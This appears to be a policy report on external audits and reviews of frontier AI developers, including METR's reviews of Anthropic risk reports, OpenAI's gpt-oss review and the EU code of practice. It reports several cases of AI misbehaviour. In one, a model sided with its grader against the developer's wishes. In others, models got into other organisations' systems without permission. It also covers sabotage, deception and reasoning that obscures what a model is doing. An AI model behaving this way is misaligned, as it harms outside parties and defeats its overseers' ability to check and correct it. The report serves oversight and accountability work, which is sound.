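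*AAL-4*, very high assurance, is adapted from arms control. Several teams with no shared dependencies check Tarn continuously, visit its sites at short notice, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn a bounty for revealing computing power the company hasn't accounted for. The auditor assumes that Tarn has the money and the motive to cheat, and the result is meant to be good enough for China and the United States to rely on in a treaty. The remaining doubts concern evasion techniques nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in long-used cryptography.

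The proposal gives very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. As of January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 as achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, because evaluators have already done similar work and because demanding more than the available auditors can do well would encourage corner-cutting. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies, which might be defined as those that have produced a system within three months of the best in the past year. These companies will encounter new dangers first, so their own statements are a poor basis for trust.

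AAL-1 is a sensible minimum for a young profession, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as proof of compliance. The paper equates reasonable assurance with AAL-2, so an auditor who certifies "substantial" compliance with the Illinois law after AAL-1 work is claiming more than the work can support.

Developers should also specify in the contract exactly what access the auditor will have, instead of relying on labels. For example, the paper calls AAL-1 access "black-box" but includes the model's written reasoning in it, which the paper elsewhere counts as gray-box.

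### One claim audited at two levels

Suppose Tarn is training Heron 2, and its safety framework states that "unreleased model weights are protected against theft". The auditor should first ask which thieves the claim covers. Tarn replies that it covers criminals and dishonest employees, but not a foreign intelligence service. Brundage and colleagues don't work through this claim, but their lists of access and methods suggest roughly the following.

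| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Security policy; list of places where Tarn keeps the weights; summary of the last outside security test; signed statement that no other copies exist | The same, plus access logs, chip-use records, incident files, full reports of past tests and repairs, and approved exceptions to the policy |
| Interviews | Head of security; manager responsible for the weights | Also the engineers who run the training computers, researchers who use the weights daily, and whoever approves exceptions |
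| Tests | Compare the documents with one another | Compare the access list with the staff list; trace copies of the weights through the logs; hire penetration testers to steal a dummy file |
| Taken on trust | The controls exist and work, and the list of copies is complete | The samples are typical, and nobody is hiding a copy |
| Conclusion | "The controls Tarn described would address the threats it named. We did not test them." | "The controls we sampled worked from April to August, with the exceptions listed." |

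At AAL-1, the auditor reads that twelve people can access the weights. The head of security confirms it, and the access list has twelve names. Questioning Heron doesn't reveal where Tarn stores Heron 2, so the technical tests that take up most of an AAL-1 audit hardly help here.

The AAL-2 auditor traces copies through the logs and finds that in May a researcher copied the weights to a second group of computers to fix a bug, and never deleted them. Sixty people can log in to those computers. The head of security didn't know about the copy, so nobody lied to the auditor. The penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, start from an ordinary employee's laptop and reach the dummy file through the second group of computers in two days. After Tarn deletes the stray copy and restricts access, the testers try again and fail. The report should describe both attempts.

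The second attempt doesn't prove that the weights are safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that although an easy break-in shows that defences are weak, a failed one doesn't show that they are strong, because a real attacker may have more skill and time. They also mention that someone could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which is very hard to detect. An auditor at AAL-2 can say that Tarn has taken competent precautions against the thieves it named. Tarn could make the auditor's job much easier by including in its evidence file a register of every copy of the weights, with the reason for each copy and its deletion date.

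### Compliance reviews and the developers' own view

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes a narrower review, which assesses only whether a company adheres to its own safety framework. The review doesn't cover whether the company obeys the law or whether the framework is good enough. The paper sets out options for who does the review, what the reviewer sees and what becomes public, and groups them into minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches.

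In a cheap version, Tarn might hire an accounting firm to read documents Tarn has selected, then announce that a review took place. In a fuller version, the accountants would bring in AI specialists, choose their own records and interviewees, and confirm that Tarn's published summary was fair. A company can start with the cheap version and add to it each year. But because it can also stop there and still say that outsiders have reviewed its compliance, readers need to know which options it chose.

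The compliance review defines the question for the auditor, and the AALs complement it by setting how thoroughly the auditor investigates that question. Commissioning a compliance review at AAL-2 would be a good way for Tarn to meet most of the Illinois requirement.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes three ways an outside assessor can meet a developer's needs. The assessor can confirm that the developer's tests measure what they should, test the same safety conclusion by a different method, or provide "supplementation", which means lending expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example during a busy period of testing. Developers can combine the three when they measure a model's abilities and when they judge whether its safeguards are sufficient.

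This realistically describes much current work, and supplementation is useful. If Tarn has no virologists, it should hire some before it tests Heron's virology. But a regulator shouldn't count such help as an independent check. The Forum's account also focuses on decisions about a model, so assessments that follow it would do little to uncover a stray copy of the weights or a safety officer whom managers ignore.

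### The case for deep access, and its costs

Auditors may need deep access to a company because the most important evidence may exist nowhere else. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) recounts a version of this argument that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made in July 2026. Nearly all outside tests examine the finished model, but Apollo expects some warning signs to appear during training and become hidden before release, perhaps because the developer trained the model to produce nicer-looking reasoning. It wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, inspect the training data, and review how the developer responded to each warning.

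Apollo has tried the simplest part of this on an OpenAI research model that had no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version of the model sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version. Someone who tested only the late version would have seen the bad behaviour but not that it had become more common during training. The result shows that such comparisons are possible, but a single scenario in an unusual model can't show how often they would reveal a danger.

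The most serious objection is the risk of leaks. An auditor with access to weights, training methods and security weaknesses is one more target for thieves, and an auditor with several clients could carry secrets between rivals. Brundage and colleagues propose precautions that companies already use in mergers, such as isolated rooms, company-issued laptops, and separate teams that each see only part of the material. Auditors who leaked would face contractual and professional penalties. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so it makes sense to give auditors only the access they need to check each claim; checking who approved Heron's release, for example, doesn't require a copy of its weights.

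Auditors also have secrets to protect. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface reveals the test questions, and the developer could train its next model on them. In August 2026, AVERI, Google DeepMind and others tried a way to prevent this on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Both sides approved the code that would run there, then sent in the encrypted questions and the model's weights. OpenMined, whose software coordinated the test, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that AVERI could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions.

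MINT Research reports that the enclave would not fully protect an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating, because AVERI could not inspect all of the code and Google's own services verified the enclave. Encryption added less than 5 percent to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The model fitted on a single chip, unlike the largest models. Even a perfect enclave would help only with testing, and not with other audit work such as interviewing safety officers.

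Delay is a fair concern because an AAL-2 audit takes months and a developer may release several models in that time. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and review releases and incidents as they occur. Software would monitor for changes between audits. Apollo argues that its training reviews could run alongside the training and never delay a release. That holds unless the reviewer finds something bad, in which case the public would want a delay.

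*Box-ticking* sets in when a company learns what the auditor measures and improves only that. If auditors always ask for minutes of a safety meeting, for example, Tarn will improve the minutes rather than its safety practices. The paper proposes letting auditors choose their own methods and widen the inquiry when they notice something odd. Auditors should also write down their tests and pass marks before seeing results, so that neither side can change the standard afterwards. A public oversight body, modelled on the one that inspects financial auditors in the United States, could have a different auditor repeat some of the work. This oversight matters as much as the auditors' freedom, because too much freedom brings back the problem of lenient auditors.

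*False reassurance* is harder to prevent, because a company gains from it. Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would lapse when a material change makes their stated assumptions untrue, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. The levels could also mislead, since a customer who sees "AAL-1" in an advertisement might easily think it is the top grade. A developer that quotes its level should state next to it what the auditor took on trust.

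*Capture* means the auditor comes to serve the client. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put more than the audit fee at risk. Regulators let Boeing itself certify 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts before two crashes killed 346 people. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39 percent reported undue pressure from managers.

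Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, keep auditing separate from consulting, and require a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. Other professions treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's income as a threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues admit that this limit would be hard to apply with so few frontier developers. Brundage has since suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding.

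In a 2025 report, Bogen, who heads research on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, also looked at an assessment's scope and at who controls it. In a CDT paper she co-wrote in September 2026, she warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", which are rules that protect large companies because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). For example, a $1 million audit would cost Tarn less than 0.2 percent of its $600 million revenue, but would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million. Lower levels for less dangerous developers would help, and so would revenue thresholds like the one in Illinois.

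CDT's paper also notes that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. The AALs are less open to that criticism than the state laws because they include some social harms, although discrimination is not among the AAL paper's main examples. Bogen's most important factor is what happens after an auditor finds a problem. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," she said in September. The AALs measure confidence in a finding but don't make a company act on it. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Tarn's weights were easy to steal, and Tarn could still leave its security unchanged unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer objected.

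### Use of the levels so far

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, but they applied that label after the review. AVERI's test of Gemini, an external evaluation of one model, has no assurance level. AVERI gave the results to Google in confidence, so the public learned that the method works but nothing about how safe the model is. AVERI took no payment for the test. It refuses money from frontier developers but accepts free model access from several, including Google DeepMind.

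The levels don't appear in the Illinois, California or New York laws or in the White House accord, though AVERI still endorsed the Illinois bill. Developers can adopt the scale by contract. Tarn, for example, could require AAL-2 work from its Illinois auditor and have the report state the level in its legally required description of the audit's method. An AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation, so the fine alone is unlikely to persuade a reluctant company to pay for one.

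## Outside reviews of safety claims at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it estimates how much danger its models pose and argues for those estimates. Since 2025, it has let METR check the arguments. METR then publishes its own view of whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusions. This makes the reviews more like audits than external evaluations are, although METR has mostly judged Anthropic's reasoning rather than whether the company followed its own rules.

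### The 2025 pilot

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues describe the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose, and conclude that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not zero. Both models were already in use, so the review could not have delayed their release.

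METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes ten weeks of work. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report, both with and without its proposed redactions. METR also received a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

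METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist," a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One item was whether Anthropic had trained the model in ways that could make its written reasoning a poor guide to what it was doing. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure of this kind was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and, without anyone having to test the model, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

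METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it finished the review. That person's account broadly matched the checklist, but one interview is weak evidence, and METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. The review would probably catch an honest error but would be much less useful if a company had decided to lie.

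METR agreed that the risk was low. It accepted the argument that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks. It "mostly" agreed with two other arguments, about deception and dangerous goals, but thought Anthropic was too confident in its tests for them. METR calls an issue *significant* if it casts real doubt on a claim without changing the main conclusion, and *critical* if it would probably change that conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version has 3 significant and 9 minor, largely because Anthropic had since rewritten its report.

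Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions too. METR considered what Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether the public lost much, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. It found the redactions small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public report describing the redacted evidence on how its models differed, so that readers would know the evidence existed and METR had seen it.

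### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR began reviewing it on February 11, 2026. Anthropic had redacted text either because it would increase the risk of misuse or because it was commercially sensitive and the public would gain too little from seeing it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of the five redactions was labelled as intellectual property but contained none. The redaction was still defensible because the text was commercially sensitive, but only someone who had read the hidden text could have noticed the wrong label.

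METR asked more than two dozen questions, and the answers eased some of its concerns and increased others. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed faults in one of its experiments that probably made a worrying score too high. METR became slightly less worried about the score and slightly more worried about undiscovered faults in the other experiments, which seems like the right response.

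METR again accepted the main conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Anthropic's assessment would have revealed dangerous goals if the model had any. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommends the first because it covers what Anthropic originally submitted. Regulators should also want a review of the original report, because a review of only the corrected version would not show how much needed correcting.

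The weakest evidence in the Opus 4.6 report, a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, came up again in the next review. Anthropic had asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. This mattered because a model that can do AI research might speed up development of more dangerous models. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met this threshold.

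At first, three of them had called it likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five, and METR's March review recorded that all of them had then changed their answers. But METR (2026) reported in May that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people thought it less than 50 percent likely and one did not say.

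Even sixteen clear answers would have shown little, because the lowest option on the form was "less than 50 percent", which covered someone who put the chance at 45 percent as well as someone who put it at zero. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR also objects to the survey's title, which referred to the threshold that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and to a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR adds that Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk.

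METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. On the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Someone who reads only the verdict ("very low risk, METR agrees") will miss that the report's argument was inadequate. An auditor under the Illinois law could not consider only the verdict, because the law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a miscounted survey result central to Anthropic's argument might be one.

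### Deeper access and heavier redaction

In its 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to do more to record incidents and share them with reviewers. Events in 2026 supported that advice. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

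When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in February and March, neither it nor Anthropic knew that a relevant incident had already happened. The incident occurred in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but a reviewer can only weigh incidents that the developer has found. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer that assembles its evidence file early may get much of the benefit of a review before the review begins.

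Anthropic's next *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists changes to two of the thresholds that trigger stricter precautions. One of them used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but an auditor should still report the result under both versions, because a developer could otherwise stay in compliance by rewriting thresholds as its models approach them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, can now demand an outside review of these reports, but The Next Web noted that it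 had not done so.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for the second review. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was getting "employee-like" access. Akinai (2026) writes in a Japanese news report that six METR staff received company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic gave up any veto over what they publish about risk.

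In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because thresholds determine what a safety framework requires. A regulator checking compliance needs to know whether a model crossed one, even if everyone agrees that catastrophic risk was low.

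Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

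| Review | When | What METR worked from | Changes Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | August 20 to October 28, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one formal interview | None |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | February 11 to March 12, 2026 | Unredacted report, more than two dozen answers | One minor point reworded |
| Automated research, February report | March 6 to May 8, 2026 | Supplementary document, answers, material from the previous review | None |
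| Misalignment, August report | Published October 20, 2026 | Internal version of the report only | No redactions; minor wording changes after feedback |
| Automated research at Anthropic | Published November 5, 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Most of the key evidence redacted |

In the last review, METR saw the most evidence but could show readers the least of what it had relied on. That is probably unavoidable when a reviewer examines a company's most valuable secrets, and a verdict from someone who has seen the evidence is worth more than a fully public review of the company's public statements. But the public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. A regulator should not have to rely on METR's word in the same way, and could ask for the unredacted text.

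### OpenAI's gpt-oss and the recommendations it declined

OpenAI's best-documented outside review covered its test methods for gpt-oss-120b, a model it prepared to release in 2025 with weights anyone could download. As OpenAI explains in the model card (the equivalent of a system card), a developer can't withdraw such a model or add safeguards later. To estimate what an attacker might achieve, OpenAI therefore trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It asked METR and others to criticise this method.

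METR (2025) says the scope of its review was intentionally narrow. A recommendation counted only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the measurement of dangerous abilities or add tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It read a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier model. It also met the researchers and made 17 recommendations.

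| Kind of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model's best performance | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Supplying other information | 3 | 1 |

METR marked six of the 17 recommendations as urgent. Two of these concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a ProtocolQA result could decide whether OpenAI rated a model as high-risk. METR asked for extra checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI did both and found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. It also described more clearly the attackers it had in mind, showed how results changed when the model had more computing time, and reported how often the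 model refused to answer.

OpenAI declined about half of the recommendations and explained its decisions to METR and in the model card. It said it had adopted 9 of the 17, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference may be the urgent recommendation that METR called "partially addressed". The low-priority suggestion for reducing the risk was made under an earlier version of the guidelines, which still allowed recommendations on that subject. The tight deadline may also help explain why OpenAI adopted recommendations for additional tests least often, since a new test takes longer to build than a graph.

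METR recommended that OpenAI publish clear criteria for rating a model as high-risk. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" that considered test results, threats and safeguards together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Some judgement is reasonable because no single test settles the question. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept to its thresholds without seeing them, and this was the recommendation a future auditor would have needed most.

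OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions. In the discussion of the missing criteria, however, it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential.

### How OpenAI arranges outside testing

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work. Independent evaluators run their own tests, reviewers criticise OpenAI's methods, as METR did for gpt-oss, and subject experts try the model on problems from their own field. OpenAI offers them money or free use of its models, and says that this compensation never depends on the results. Some organisations decline the money. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they want to publish for confidential material and factual accuracy.

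A factual check is useful because outsiders make mistakes. But a company can also object to a conclusion it dislikes by calling it inaccurate, and a tester who needs the company's approval has little power to resist.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced longer assessments inside the company by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for scope, a secure site, disputes, talks with employees, conflicts of interest, waiting periods between jobs, and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks spent on OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

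Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and the questions they will investigate. Narrow access can still produce results. In October, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and OpenAI extended the coverage. But OpenAI has to agree in advance on where the assessors will look.

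### What an engagement letter has to settle

An engagement letter is the contract that sets the terms of an audit or review. Most of the difficulties at Anthropic and OpenAI came from terms that could have been settled at the start. Suppose Tarn hires a reviewer to check its safety claims about Heron.

| Term | What Tarn's letter could say | The experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The exact claims under review, and a right to report other serious problems | METR could not address whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss |
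| Access | A list of records, at least eight staff interviews, and written reasons for any refusal | METR managed one formal interview in its 2025 review |
| Model version | Build numbers, including internal builds, and prompt notice of changes | METR thought Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 to borrow much reassurance from it |
| Time | Dates for documents, draft findings, Tarn's reply and publication, all before launch | The 2025 and early 2026 reviews covered models already in use |
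| Pay | A fixed fee and testing costs, owed whatever the reviewer finds | OpenAI says its payments never depend on results |
| Security | Where the reviewer keeps Tarn's material, and notice of any break-in within 24 hours | Attackers stole a METR access key in March 2026 |
| Right to publish | Tarn may redact listed kinds of information within 14 days, but has no veto | Anthropic could have blocked METR's earlier reviews altogether |
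| Disagreement | Both sides publish their views, and corrections don't replace the original findings | METR published two versions of its reviews in early 2026 |

The security term protects Tarn. METR (2026) disclosed that a stolen key gave access only to public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. Publicly describing near misses is a better sign in a reviewer than claiming never to have had any.

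Access and independence can conflict. Anthropic wants evaluators who own none of its shares and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But METR's team works on Anthropic's hardware, which is the kind of operational dependence that California's agency must consider when it designates auditors. Tarn could address this by guaranteeing access until the report is published and requiring a written explanation to its board if anyone ends that access early.

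The right to publish will probably take longest to negotiate. Anthropic never used its veto over METR's reviews, and METR regarded a check for secrets as reasonable. But even an unused veto can have an effect, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften a sentence in advance. METR's newer terms are better because they let METR say whether the developer redacted anything and whether its findings depend on the missing text. Apollo Research obtained a similar right from OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Tarn's letter should include both rights and let the reviewer give the full text to a regulator that asks for it.

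The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations in three areas: independence, access and transparency. Most terms in the table fit into one of these areas. Pay falls under independence, model version and time fall under access, and publication falls under transparency. A general veto is hard to reconcile with either independence or transparency, so Tarn could not credibly claim to follow the spirit of the standard if it kept one. Security and the handling of disagreement don't clearly fit any of the three areas, so Tarn would need to draft those clauses with particular care.

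A letter should also say what the reviewer will report about each test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose that developers who test for chemical and biological dangers report how each test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how people did on the same questions. Anthropic's survey would have looked weak if reported this way, because readers would have seen that it covered sixteen people, offered "less than 50 percent" as its lowest option, and included follow-up questions for five of them.

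### A short safety case

All these terms depend on the developer having made a claim clear enough to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that talk of auditing is therefore ahead of the science. She has a point about the science, but a developer can at least set out its reasoning as a safety case. Anthropic's August report does this for misalignment, with eight numbered claims, some split into sub-claims, and a list of limitations.

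Tarn's version could be much shorter. It wants its engineers to use Heron for writing internal software.

| Part | What Tarn writes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Until March 31, 2029, engineers can use Heron build 7.2 for internal software with a very low risk that it causes serious harm outside Tarn | The two arguments below |
| Argument 1 | Heron can't complete, unaided, the long projects that serious harm would require | Logs of 60 one-day programming projects, none completed; a survey of 20 engineers |
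| Argument 2 | Tarn's controls would stop a harmful change before it left the company | Permission records showing no access to customers' systems; a drill in which staff caught 38 of 40 planted faults |
| Weakest link | Tarn has not shown that serious harm would take longer than a one-day project | None yet |

The reviewer starts with the 60 projects. Heron succeeded at none of them, but if they are a fair sample, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. (When something never happens in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its rate at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by *n*.) The reviewer rescores ten of the logs and asks how many attempts Heron had at each project. The survey deserves less weight, and almost none if Tarn used Anthropic's answer options.

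The weakest part of the first argument is the assumption that serious harm takes more than a day's work, which Tarn has not supported. Even a perfect test of one-day projects supports the argument only if that assumption is true. METR raised a similar objection to the Opus 4.6 report, asking for testable statements about what a model would need to be able to do, and dropped it after Anthropic revised the text. Tarn could ask its engineers and an outside specialist to write down the shortest realistic route to serious harm, then test Heron on projects of that length.

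This would be a significant issue on METR's scale. It undermines the first argument, but the second could still support the main claim if the permission records are correct, so the reviewer should check those next. If Heron turns out to have a password for one customer's server, that undermines the second argument too, and the issue becomes critical. Tarn would then have to remove the access and find out what Heron had done with it before anyone could rely on the main claim.

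## The EU code of practice: the model report and its external evaluators

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce severe risks. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code that sets out one way to do this. Developers who follow the code's Safety and Security chapter send an unredacted report on each new model to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They usually have outsiders test the model first. This testing is external evaluation because the AI Office, rather than the outsiders, decides whether the developer obeyed the law.

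### What a developer gains by signing

The legal duties come from the EU's AI Act. Article 53 covers general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a guide to demonstrating compliance with both articles, but following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Signing therefore spares a developer from devising and defending its own method.

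The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Newswav, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. All these companies must obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, whether or not they signed.

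The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents.

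### The model report, part by part

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter of the code in full. If Tarn has signed the chapter and the upgraded Heron goes on sale in the EU on July 17, 2028, the same day as in Illinois, Tarn owes the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report with the following parts.

*Model description.* Tarn describes Heron's design, training and abilities, how people use it, and how it differs from Tarn's earlier models. The description must cover every version on sale or in use, including an internal build with no filter. Tarn also supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions Heron receives before a user types anything) and a list of topics on which Heron should refuse to help. The training records and a register of builds would support this part.

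*Reasons for going ahead.* This part is in effect a safety case. Tarn must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how it reached the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The minutes and signed approvals are the natural evidence.

The justification must include a safety margin that allows for weak tests and later improvements in the model. Heron's final biology score was three points below Tarn's threshold, a gap within the margin of error. An Illinois auditor could only recommend a rule for such close results, but under the code Tarn would have to explain to a regulator why three points are enough, which would be difficult.

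*Risk analysis.* The code requires every signatory to analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Tarn estimates the probability and severity of each, then compares Heron with and without its safeguards. It must report all relevant test results, with the scoring method and any human scores on the same questions. Tarn would therefore have to report both the 31 percent score from Heron's first biology test and the 37 percent from its second.

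Tarn must also attach at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice stops Tarn from picking flattering examples, but five is too few to check a score. If Tarn had marked 10 percent of the answers wrongly, there would be a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) that five samples included none of the errors. With 50 samples, that chance falls to about half a percent. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and should whenever a decision depends on one score.

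*Mitigations.* Tarn describes each safeguard and its limitations. For security, it must state which thieves it is defending against, including insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Under the code, Tarn should also keep an internal register of every device that holds unreleased weights, which would have exposed the forgotten copy of Heron 2. Filter settings, results of attacks on the filter, access lists and the register are suitable evidence. Tarn also outlines how it plans to develop Heron over the next six months.

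In its model report, Tarn includes or links to any available reports by its outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explains why it chose those evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it has to show which exception applied. The evaluators keep control over publication of their findings.

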